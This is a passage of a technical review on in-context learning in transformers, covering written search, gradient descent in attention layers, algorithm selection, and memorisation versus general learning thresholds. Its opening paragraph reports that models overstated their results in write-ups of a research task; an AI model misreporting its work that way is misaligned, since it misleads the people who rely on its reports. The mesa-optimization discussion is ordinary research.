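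OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

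*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six recent models that Epoch gave tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which is the opposite of what a search should produce. One of these models was GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced the spanning tree algorithm.

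Part of the explanation may be that some results are easier to check than others. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. A research report has no such test, and Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that judges its first draft to be good has no reason to write another. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, and argues that in much of AI research it is not easy to verify.

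This doesn't fully explain the October result, because the models could measure how well a training method worked. But each measurement required an expensive experiment, whereas checking a step in a proof takes only some more text. The models also had a far smaller budget than the $100,000 that went into each of Anthropic's attacks. Owen and Bye compared the models with only one human invention, so the 15% could be unusually low or high. The two sets of results are compatible if written search works well when testing a candidate takes few resources and the model keeps going, and poorly when either condition fails.

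### Learned search or imitated problem-solving

Models could have learned to search in writing in two ways. They may have imitated human text, which includes forum threads, lecture notes and transcripts in which someone tries an idea, finds a flaw and tries another. A model that predicts such documents will write the same sequence of moves, which would fit the averaging view. Or training across many problems may have taught the model a method of searching that works, whether or not people write that way. This would be meta-learning, with the search written out in the text instead of hidden in the activations.

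The Countdown experiment supports a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Llama needed examples of backtracking before reinforcement learning could help it much, which suggests that it learned the moves by imitation. But examples with wrong answers also worked, so Llama was not copying solutions, and its later success depended on learning when to use each move. ORBIT's results also fit this account. The summaries of failed attempts read like something a person would write, but performance in Mastermind improved only when training rewarded doing better over several episodes.

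Kothapalli and colleagues come closer to excluding imitation, because their tokens had no meaning and their models had never seen human text. The models still learned to infer and carry out new procedures in writing. However, the training examples supplied the intermediate steps and contained no false starts, so the experiment doesn't show that models can learn to backtrack without examples to copy.

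Some recent proofs don't look like human work. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard many optimisation problems are to solve even approximately, relies on a new kind of code, a scheme for representing data with redundancy. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, described its construction as "some alien craziness" in messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, though she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. A strange proof is some evidence that the model didn't simply imitate human solutions. It is weaker evidence about the search itself, since ordinary human trial and error, continued for a billion tokens, might also produce a strange proof.

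Researchers could run a cleaner test by removing every passage with a false start from the training data, training a model on the rest, and then applying reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If the model still backtracked, it could not have learned to do so by imitation. Another test would use problems where human habits work poorly. For example, people tend to change one thing at a time, but in some games it is more efficient to change several at once. After enough training on such games, a model that had learned to search should abandon the human habit and use the better one in new games too.

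Both tests assume that the model uses what it writes. Researchers can check this by editing the text partway through. In the prompt with odd and even numbers, they could replace the model's correct remark that doubling fails on the second example with a false one that it fits, then let the model continue. The query should be 6 rather than 5, because doubling and the true rule both give 10 for 5, but for 6 doubling gives 12 and the true rule gives 16. A switch from 16 to 12 would show that the written check was part of the computation. If the answer stayed at 16, the model might have reread the examples and caught the error, or it might have worked out the rule before writing anything.

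That last possibility matters even if most of the search is in the text. Before a model writes "try doubling", a forward pass has already picked doubling from all the rules it could have proposed, and no written test guided that choice. Good proposals keep a written search short, so part of choosing an algorithm has to happen inside the network.

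## Can a single forward pass choose between learning algorithms?

A network can choose between learning algorithms without writing anything down only if it can run one within its fixed number of layers. Fitting a line is the best-studied case. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) established the usual design for these experiments. In that paper, each input was a list of 20 numbers and the output was a weighted sum of them. Researchers draw new random weights for every prompt, use them to compute the examples' outputs, and train a small transformer from scratch to predict the output for one more input. Since the weights change with every prompt, the network can't memorise them and has to work out the answer from the examples.

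### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Suppose a network fits a line by gradient descent and predicts Wx for an input x. With N examples in the prompt and a learning rate of η, one step changes W by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave explicit weights with which a single attention head performs this step. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is

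$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

An attention head can compute this kind of sum, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as the keys and the example outputs as the values. This requires linear attention, which uses the raw match between query and key as the weight. Standard transformers first apply a function called softmax, which turns the weights into positive numbers that add up to one.

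For the prompt 1→3, 2→5, 3→7, 4→?, we put a constant 1 in front of each input so that the line can have an intercept. The inputs are then (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3), and their dot products with the query (1,4) are 5, 9 and 13. With η = 0.1, the prediction is 0.1/3 × (3×5 + 5×9 + 7×13) = 5.03, a little over halfway from 0 to the correct answer, 9. The same layer also subtracts the new line's prediction for each example from that example's output. The next layer fits a line to what remains and adds its prediction for the query to the first layer's.

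| Layers | Implied line | What remains of 3, 5 and 7 | Prediction for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00, 5.00, 7.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.13x + 0.50 | 1.37, 2.23, 3.10 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 1.64x + 0.72 | 0.64, 1.00, 1.36 | 7.27 |
| 3 | 1.86x + 0.82 | 0.31, 0.45, 0.59 | 8.27 |

The network doesn't store the slope or the intercept anywhere. It only keeps the remainders and the running prediction.

A single step of gradient descent from zero weights is also a kind of lookup, because it sums the examples' outputs, weighted by how well their inputs match the query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out this equivalence, but argue that it doesn't hold with more layers, since the later ones work on the remaining errors. So in a one-layer network, "it runs gradient descent" and "it copies from similar examples" can describe the same computation.

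### What training finds

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on prompts with ten examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights nearly coincided with the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss as either. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. They behaved much like a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step so that the error shrinks more evenly in all directions.

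Standard attention matched gradient descent less closely. A single softmax layer could not reproduce a step of gradient descent, although two heads can approximate it if the second cancels an unwanted offset in the first. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step. Its first layer seemed to be used for joining each input to its output, much as the first head in an induction circuit copies information from one position to the next.

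Also in 2022, Akyürek and colleagues constructed transformers that perform steps of gradient descent or of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of strength λ on large weights (*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*). A transformer that can implement these methods won't necessarily learn them, so they also compared trained transformers with standard methods. When each input had eight numbers and the outputs had no noise, a 16-layer transformer's predictions were close to those of exact least squares, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour averaging or one step of gradient descent. When the prompt had fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fitted them perfectly, and the transformer's predictions followed the set with the smallest weights. With noisy outputs, its predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the λ derived from Bayes'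 rule.

The best-matching method also changed with depth. Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. To select an algorithm from the prompt, one network has to change its method while its weights stay fixed. These results don't show that, because each depth is a separate network with its own weights.

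Later work extends the gradient-descent account to classification. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a single layer with a gradient-descent procedure as its teacher, and the learned weights almost exactly match the pattern the theory predicts. This shows that training can reach such weights when the target is a gradient step, which is a weaker result than reaching them without a teacher.

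### A learning algorithm from next-token prediction

The regression networks were trained on prompts laid out as learning problems, whereas language models are trained on running text. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer to language-model training by training networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers, and in the simplest sequences a matrix W* turned each item into the next, plus some noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so a network could predict well only by inferring the pattern from the items so far.

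The clearest result was that a single trained linear attention layer carried out almost exactly one step of gradient descent on the prediction errors for the earlier items. In six-layer linear networks, the weights were regular enough for the researchers to describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy. But the compressed formula was hard to interpret, so they trained probes, small models that predict a quantity from a network's activations. The probes predicted the next item more accurately with each layer, as one would expect if the layers were gradually improving a fit. They also got better at predicting a version of the current item rescaled in a way that would make gradient descent converge faster.

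Complete transformers, with softmax and feed-forward blocks, behaved similarly. Their first layers joined consecutive items into input-output pairs. As the sequences grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers also replaced individual attention layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. Replacing a layer after the first hardly changed the loss if the items contained enough numbers. This is evidence that the networks weren't copying from the single best match, since that relies on softmax to pick out one position.

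Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the same networks few-shot regression prompts, a format absent from their training. The error fell as examples were added, so a learner that arose from next-token prediction could be reused for regression. It was not a very good regression learner because it still paired every item with the next one. A prompt that runs 1, 3, 2, 5, 3, 7 contains the true pairs 1→3, 2→5 and 3→7, but the learner also uses the false pairs 3→2 and 5→3. A line fitted to all five pairs has a slope of about −0.1 instead of 2.

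The false pairs also explain why the error rose briefly before it fell, as it does in some language models. When the researchers tuned a separator token and placed it between examples, the error dropped considerably. Without the token, the network applied its only procedure to a format that required a different one.

Von Oswald and colleagues call this procedure a mesa-optimizer. The term is easy to defend in the single-layer case, because the layer takes a step that reduces an error on the prompt's data. The procedure fits a different matrix to each sequence but always uses the same method, so it isn't a search over algorithms.

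### Testing the data or validating the methods

Bai and colleagues' constructions add a choice of method. In their first mechanism, the network tests the data before choosing. In their example, it checks whether every output in the data is 0 or 1, which would make the task classification. Each output scores one if it is 0 or 1 and zero if it is clearly different from both, and the network averages the scores. Outputs of 3, 5 and 7 give an average score of zero, so the network runs least squares, while outputs of 0, 1 and 1 give an average score of one, so it runs logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an output is 1. A single attention layer with six heads is enough for the test.

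Some differences between tasks are harder to detect from a simple summary of the outputs. Suppose the outputs are weighted sums of the inputs plus noise, and the noise level varies from prompt to prompt. Ridge regression should use a larger penalty when the noise level is higher. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, the best penalty is λ = dσ²/N, where d is the number of inputs, σ the noise level and N the number of examples. With 20 inputs and 20 examples, the best penalty is 0.01 for a noise level of 0.1 and 0.25 for a noise level of 0.5. The second mechanism handles this case by running every candidate on some of the examples and checking the results on the others.

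Suppose a prompt has 30 examples. The network fits two ridge regressions, one with each penalty, to the first 20 and tests both on the remaining 10. Their mean errors on those 10 are 0.8 and 1.1. The network can then combine their predictions using weights proportional to exp(−10 × mean error), which are e⁻⁸ for the first and e⁻¹¹ for the second. The first weight is about 20 times the second (e³), so when scaled to sum to 1, they are about 95% and 5%. If the two regressions predict 4 and 5 for the new input, the network outputs about 4.05.

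This soft choice is very close to Bayesian averaging. The 10 in the exponent is the number of held-out examples. If the error is half the squared difference and the noise has variance one, exp(−10 × error) is proportional to the probability that a fitted method assigns to the ten held-out outputs. Weighting the methods by that probability is Bayes' rule with equal priors. The exact Bayesian predictor for this problem is also a weighted mixture of ridge regressions, but it uses all 30 examples to both fit and weight them, and it accounts for the different noise level that goes with each penalty.

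The version that Bai and colleagues construct makes a sharper cut. It averages only the methods whose validation error is within a small margin of the best, so with any margin below 0.3 the second regression in the example would get no weight at all. Even so, they prove that with enough inputs and examples its error exceeds that of the exact Bayesian predictor by at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log K}{N}\right)^{1/3},$$

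where K is the number of noise levels. This bound halves when the prompt has eight times as many examples. With long prompts, a network that selects and a network that averages will therefore give nearly the same answers.

### Trained networks that appear to select

Bai and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures of tasks. One network, trained on prompts with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5, came close to the best possible error on both, which no ridge regression with a single fixed penalty could do. Networks trained on only one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. Another network, trained on regression and classification prompts, matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification after 40 examples, although the prompts did not name the task.

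They conclude that such a network is probably selecting algorithms to some extent. This is plausible for regression and classification, since the two methods differ in kind. The noise experiment has a simpler explanation. A network could estimate the noise from the prompt and adjust a single penalty to match, without running two regressions or comparing them.

Training doesn't always find a method that a transformer could implement. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer with enough layers can approximate Lasso, a regression method that pushes small weights to exactly zero. This helps in sparse regression, where most of the weights are zero (17 of 20 in their experiment). The 12-layer network they trained on sparse regression alone beat least squares and matched Lasso at some penalty settings, but it did worse than Lasso at the best setting. On their other four single-task problems,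 the trained networks did about as well as the best standard method.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, looked for two algorithms for the same task. The inputs were strings of bits and the task was to learn a conjunction, a rule that outputs 1 only when certain bits have certain values. An ordinary prompt contains random examples. A teaching sequence is a short list of examples that only one rule in the class can fit. For the rule "the first bit is 1 and the third is 0" on five bits, four examples suffice:

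- 10000→1 and 11011→1, which agree only on the first and third bits, so no other bit can matter;
- 00000→0, which shows that the first bit matters;
- 10100→0, which shows that the third bit matters.

Transformers trained on prompts that begin with a teaching sequence, a series of examples that settles the rule, predicted perfectly as soon as the sequence ended but did poorly on random examples. Transformers trained on random examples needed further examples even after a teaching sequence. A third transformer, trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt, did about as well on each kind as the transformer trained only on that kind. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that it learned two algorithms and runs whichever one suits the prompt.

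The specialists do seem to have learned different procedures, but the third network might have only one. After a teaching sequence, only one rule fits the examples, so any learner that always picks a consistent rule will find it. The textbook method for conjunctions does this. It starts with every possible condition and deletes those that a positive example violates. After 10000→1 and 11011→1, only the two correct conditions are left. The same method works on random examples, and Bhattamishra and colleagues report that transformers learn conjunctions from about as few random examples as known algorithms do. The mixed training could have produced one method that handles both teaching sequences and random examples, in which case the network would not be choosing between algorithms.

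Another of their tasks was parity, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Transformers trained on parity stayed near chance even after 140 random examples, which is enough for a standard method, Gaussian elimination, to find the rule. But when the prompts began with teaching sequences, the transformers learned parities over a few bits perfectly. A model can select only among methods it learned in training, and these transformers didn't learn one for parity from random examples.

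A transformer can also choose between possible structures for a sequence. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on particular earlier tokens, and those tokens differ between sequences. An attention-only transformer needs three layers to infer this dependence from the context and copy accordingly. The paper describes this as choosing the correct structure among those seen during training, which is selection in the strict sense.

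### Likelihood-ratio tests

In all these experiments, researchers compare a network with standard methods to see which one it matches best. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) uses problems for which the best decision rule is known from theory. Each prompt contains labelled points from two random sources, and the network must identify which source produced a new point. The best rule computes the new point's likelihood under each source and compares the ratio of the two likelihoods with a threshold.

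This ratio depends on a different property of the point in each task. In one task, the sources have different centres and the same spread, so the ratio depends on how far the point lies along the line between the centres. In the other, both sources are centred on zero but have different spreads, so only the point's distance from zero matters. For example, in one dimension with spreads of 1 and 2, a point at 0 is twice as likely to come from the narrow source, while a point at 3 is about 15 times as likely to come from the wide one.

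Two-layer transformers scored 83.0% on the task with different spreads, compared with 84.0% for an ideal classifier given the true parameters. On the task with different centres, they scored 78.3% and the ideal classifier scored 84.6%. Shuffling the labels reduced the network's accuracy on this second task to chance, so it was not just sorting the points into clusters. Its outputs also correlated only weakly with those of a method that averages the labels of nearby points.

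Chaudhry and Gadkari then looked at when the answer appears inside the network. On the task with different centres, heads in the first layer already pushed strongly towards the final answer, as if they were voting. On the task with different spreads, those heads contributed little and the answer emerged only at the end, as expected if the first layer has to compute squared distances before the second can use them. They interpret this as the network adapting its depth to the task, but call the evidence correlational. Removing the first-layer heads from a single network that handles both tasks would be a good test of selection. If the network switches between a voting method and a sequential one, removing them should affect the two tasks quite differently.

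### When earlier examples conflict with later ones

A network that chooses its method based on the prompt can be misled by it. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear functions of the inputs and on quadratic functions, which used the inputs' squares. Each training prompt contained a single function. At test time, the prompts switched partway from a linear function to a quadratic one, and the network had to predict an output of the quadratic.

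The error grew with the number of linear examples that came first. Additional quadratic examples reduced it, but each one helped less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when the prompts switched from quadratic to linear. Recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered fastest on quadratic queries, but they had partly lost the ability to handle linear ones. Networks trained on a random mixture recovered least, even though they saw both kinds of function throughout training.

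A validating network would show this kind of interference if it gave all the examples equal weight. After ten linear examples and three quadratic ones, the linear method fits ten of thirteen, so the network would choose it even though the query is quadratic. A selector that counted only recent examples would recover quickly. But an averager would have trouble too, because its prior assumes that no prompt switches between kinds of function, and neither kind fits a prompt that does. Rød and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how networks weigh old examples than of whether they select or average.

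### Looking inside the choice

The studies so far offer three kinds of evidence. A construction shows what a transformer's weights could do, as Bai and colleagues' proof does for Lasso. A behavioural match shows that a network's outputs resemble those of a known method, but other methods may produce the same outputs. Only an intervention on the network's internals can show that a particular quantity helps to produce the answer. (A one-layer linear network is an exception, because its weights are simple enough to read off the whole computation.)

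Finding a quantity in a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Akyürek and colleagues could read a running sum of inputs times outputs from about layer 7 of their network and the fitted weights from about layer 12, the order in which a least-squares calculation would produce them. But the network might have computed its answer another way, with these quantities present as by-products. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) centers on this distinction. It studies transformers trained on a task about numbers in different bases, which they solve almost perfectly on new combinations of number and base. It tests separately whether the quantities in the mathematical solution are present in the activations and whether the network uses them to produce the answer, which only a causal test can show.

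*In-Context Algebra* (2025) examines four mechanisms in a single transformer trained on sequences of algebraic facts. The paper runs causal tests by moving activations between paired prompts, as Gao and Gao did. The network can copy a fact it has already seen, or use an earlier fact about ab to answer a query about ba. It can also recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and use earlier facts to rule out answers.

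This suggests that one set of weights holds several procedures and that the prompt determines which one produces the answer. It is better evidence for this than a behavioural match. The network may not need a separate component to choose between them. A copying head always runs, but it contributes little when the prompt has nothing to copy, so the other mechanisms determine the answer.

*Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (2026) looks for a more explicit choice. Its benchmark prompts fit two or four families of solver, and the transformers never see a label for the right one. The paper warns that a network can seem to prefer one solver because of the prompt's wording, or because it blends smoothly between solvers, so accuracy alone cannot show that the network chose a solver. In the larger networks, it finds internal variables that track the family and affect the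 output when the researchers alter them. It calls these tests converging evidence, not direct proof of a discrete internal algorithm.

No comparable test exists for Bai and colleagues' validation mechanism. In the ridge example, researchers would look for activations that hold the validation errors, 0.8 and 1.1, and swap them while leaving the prompt and both fitted regressions unchanged. If the network uses these errors to choose between the regressions, the weights should switch to 5% and 95%, and the output should move from 4.05 to 4.95. If the output did not change, either the errors were by-products or the network was doing something other than validation.

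### Choosing from a fixed menu

Even a successful swap would demonstrate selection, not search, because the candidate algorithms are already in the weights. In the earlier prompt 1→2, 2→12, 3→6, 4→14, 5→?, the rule doubles odd numbers and adds ten to even ones, so the correct answer is 10. Fitting a line gives 3x + 1 and predicts 16, while copying the nearest example predicts 14. Both methods do badly on held-out examples. A network with only these two methods can pick either or blend them, but every blend lies between 14 and 16.

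A longer list of candidate algorithms helps only if it includes the right one, and each addition takes up more of the network. In Bai and colleagues' construction, the number of attention heads grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because the network runs them all in parallel. A search can reuse the same components to try candidates one after another, but within a single forward pass each new attempt takes up more layers.

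A network with ten optional operations that it could switch on or off could form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 procedures, most of which it might never have used in training. If it set all ten switches directly from features of the prompt, it would still be selecting a procedure, though from a much larger set. If it tried one setting, measured the error and changed a switch in response, it would be searching. The mixtures in these experiments contain two to four kinds of task, too few to tell whether trained networks can select from such a large set or search through it.

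## Does diverse training produce general learning or memory of the training tasks?

If the storage argument is right, a network trained on a few tasks will memorise them, while one trained on enough tasks will learn a procedure that also works on new ones. Researchers have tested this by changing the number of training tasks and little else. They used small networks and artificial tasks, so in several experiments they could calculate the predictions of a learner that had memorised the training tasks perfectly and those of a general learner, then check which the network's predictions resembled more.

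In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built their tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they applied the same random linear map to the pixels of every image and shuffled the labels, so that in one task every 3 might be labelled 7. The transformer received labelled images from one task in its prompt and had to predict the label of the next image. By default, the transformers had four layers and represented each token with 256 numbers.

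Transformers trained on few tasks labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start of the prompt, and further examples did not help. With more training tasks, accuracy improved over the course of the prompt, but only on tasks from training, so the transformers were probably using the examples to identify the task. With at least 8,192 training tasks, accuracy also improved on new tasks. The change was abrupt. In a smaller network, it came at about 6,000 tasks, and training runs that differed only in their random starting weights almost always produced either a network that had memorised the training tasks or one that could learn new ones.

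Kirsch and colleagues also trained ordinary feed-forward networks, which saw one image at a time and so could not learn from a prompt. The number of tasks these networks could handle grew in proportion to their size, while transformers above a certain size could handle a seemingly unlimited number. Both results match the storage argument's prediction. However, gradient descent had trouble finding the general solution. In one experiment, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. The delay disappeared when they used one fixed labelling for part of each batch, which gave the transformer something easy to memorise first.

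### A threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks for which they could calculate both ideal predictors. Each task was a fixed set of eight weights, and the output was the weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The predictor with a perfect memory is the Bayesian average over the training tasks. The general predictor is ridge regression, which is the best method when the weights can take any value and follow a bell curve.

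Suppose training contained only the rules y = 2x and y = 5x, and a prompt gives the examples 1→3 and 2→6, which follow the new rule y = 3x. At Raventós and colleagues' noise level, the averager gives almost all its weight to 2x and predicts 8 for an input of 4. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 15/5.25 = 2.86 and predicts 11.4, close to the correct 12. More examples of the new rule move ridge regression's prediction closer to 12, but the averager's prediction stays at 8.

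Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the averager and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and they found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Adding prompts from the same tasks made the transformer more like the averager below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. A four-layer transformer had a lower threshold, at roughly 2,900 tasks. The threshold rose with the number of layers and the width of the network, and fell when training penalised large weights more heavily.

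Above the threshold, the transformer behaves like ridge regression, which conflicts with the simplest version of the averaging view. Averaging over the training tasks gives the lowest possible training loss for any number of tasks, so the transformer has not fully minimised its loss. Doing slightly worse on the training tasks allows it to do better on new ones. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. But ridge regression is also a Bayesian average, taken over every possible set of weights instead of the finite list in training. The transformer has apparently learned the family its tasks came from. It did not need a search for this, since ridge regression is a single formula.

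### Four strategies for one sequence

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so a table of these probabilities defines the chain. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 512-symbol sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, most with ten possible symbols.

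A network can predict the next symbol from memory, by Bayesian averaging over the Markov chains it was trained on, or it can ignore those chains and estimate a new one from the sequence. Either method can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four strategies.

For a small example, take two symbols and two equally common training chains. In chain 1, A is followed by B half the time and B is followed by A a quarter of the time, so about a third of the symbols are As. In chain 2, A is followed by B 10% of the time and B is followed by A 20% of the time, so about two thirds are As. The prompt is ABABABABA, and the strategies give these probabilities that the next symbol is B:

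| | From single symbols | From pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a known chain | 23% | 50% |
| Estimate a new chain | 44% | 83% |

The prompt has five As and four Bs, which favours chain 2 by two to one, so single-symbol retrieval mostly uses that chain's 10%. The pairs favour chain 1 by about 1,500 to one, because A and B alternate much more often there, and pair retrieval gives that chain's 50%. Single-symbol estimation just reports that four of the nine symbols are Bs. Pair estimation counts how often B has followed A:

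$$P(\text{B next}\mid\text{A now})=\frac{1+n_{AB}}{k+n_A}=\frac{1+4}{2+4}\approx 83\%.$$

Here n_AB is the number of times B has followed A, n_A is the number of times any symbol has followed A, and k is the number of possible symbols. The added 1 and k stop the estimate from jumping to 0 or 100% after one or two observations.

If the source always alternates, the probability that pair estimation assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 100% as the sequence grows. Retrieval can never assign more than 50%, because neither training chain switches symbols with a higher probability than that. Retrieval is more accurate on short sequences from the training chains. For example, if chain 1 has produced ABBA, the true probability that B comes next is 50%. Pair retrieval predicts 44%, while pair estimation predicts 67%. Retrieval therefore has the lower training loss, but estimation works on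 a much wider range of chains.

To find out which strategy a transformer used, Park and colleagues shuffled the symbols in its prompt. Shuffling destroys the information in pairs but keeps the frequencies of single symbols, so a transformer that does much worse afterwards must have relied on pairs. They also gave it sequences from new chains and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random ones. Transformers trained on few chains retrieved, while those trained on many estimated. When transformers were compared at the same early point in training, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at 64 training chains, and above that number the transformers did about as well on new chains as on training chains.

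The ability did not always last. With 128 training chains, the error on both those chains and new ones fell after about 600 training steps, when induction heads formed. With further training, the error rose again on new chains but not on the training chains. Park and colleagues could also reconstruct training chains from the neurons of transformers that used retrieval, including those that had gone back to it.

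A weighted blend of the four strategies reproduced the transformers' predictions almost exactly. The weights changed during training, but at each point Park and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all sequences. So the good fit doesn't show that a transformer selects a strategy to suit its prompt. Gradient descent had already set the blend, and the prompt affected only what each strategy predicted.

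A transformer four times as wide memorised more, and it estimated pairs only when trained on 1,024 or more chains, 16 times as many as the narrower one needed. Raventós and colleagues also found that larger networks needed more tasks to learn in general, whereas Kirsch and colleagues found that only sufficiently large networks did so. This is probably because extra capacity helps with whichever solution needs more of it. Counting pairs of symbols takes little capacity, so a larger network mainly gains room to memorise. Learning to classify scrambled images from examples takes more, and a small network may be unable to do it.

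### The circuits for retrieving and estimating

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how a two-layer transformer carries out all four strategies by removing the connections between its components one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The two pair strategies used quite different circuits.

Pair estimation uses an induction head that averages over all its matches and stores nothing about any particular chain. In ABABABABA, the current symbol is A and the matches are the four Bs that followed earlier As, so the circuit predicts B.

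For pair retrieval, the first layer turns each neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last feed-forward block, ψ, combines the average with the current symbol to produce the probabilities for the next one:

$$\varphi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \text{prediction}=\psi(s_n,\varphi).$$

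The average φ is a task vector, a summary of which chain the sequence probably came from. Gibson and colleagues call the whole circuit a task recognition head. To test it, they took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the transformer processed a sequence from a different chain. The transformer then predicted using the first chain's probabilities.

They also tried to read two quantities from the task vectors: the frequencies of pairs in the sequence, and the probability that each training chain had produced the sequence. The results suggest that the vectors encode the chain probabilities, which are the weights in a Bayesian average. This is unusually direct evidence that a network can compute such an average internally and not just match its output.

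The same structure can also support general learning. If the task vector is large enough to hold the whole table of pair probabilities, and there are enough training chains, the last block can learn to read the probabilities from the vector instead of recalling a stored chain. So finding a task vector in a network doesn't prove that the network has memorised its tasks. Neither the memorising version nor the general one searches over algorithms, because both apply the same fixed steps to every prompt.

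### Two thresholds and a temporary ability

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds with different causes. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on how quickly each circuit forms. An induction head takes about the same number of training steps to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with each additional chain. The circuit that predicts better early on gains influence over the output, and gradient descent then improves it more than the other, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Below this threshold, the model memorises the chains first and never forms an induction head.

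In 64 training runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed early or had still not formed after 50,000 steps. When the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. The doubling suggests that the threshold does not depend only on how many chains the network can store.

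The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, does seem to depend on storage. Gibson and colleagues studied it in a simplified network that contained only the task recognition head. Removing a layer from the block that turns the task vector into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold, while changing the depth of the block that encodes the pairs made little difference. Enlarging the task vector made the threshold much higher. The network seems able to distinguish more chains than it can store tables for.

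Between 94 and 7,000 chains, general learning appears first and memory replaces it. The induction head forms early and works on any chain. But retrieval has a lower loss on the training chains, so gradient descent continues to build the task recognition head until it takes over. The closer the number of chains K is to 7,000, the longer this takes, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(7000-K)^2}.$$

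By this formula, the general phase lasts about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. Above 7,000, the network should stay general indefinitely, though no experiment can run long enough to confirm this. Between the thresholds, whether a network generalizes depends partly on when its developers stop training it.

The same paper helps explain how gradient descent can find the general circuit, the condition that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. The two halves of an induction head are of little use without each other, but Gibson and colleagues show that small regularities in the data make each half slightly useful on its own. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little even before the second half exists. These regularities have almost nothing to do with the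 final method, but they push the weights towards it. A search over algorithms would have more parts than an induction head, and nobody has shown that natural data contain a similar series of small rewards for building such a search.

### Trading loss against complexity

A race between circuits explains when general learning appears, but not why training would favour the general solution over others that fit the data equally badly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training weighs how well a strategy predicts the data against how complex it is. They treat a trained network as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which averages over the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which averages over the whole family. The odds between them are

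$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K,$$

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is the loss that memorising saves on the training tasks. ΔK measures how much more complex the memorising predictor is, and it grows with the number of tasks to store. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard compression software, then raise the result to a power β that reflects how strongly the network resists complexity.

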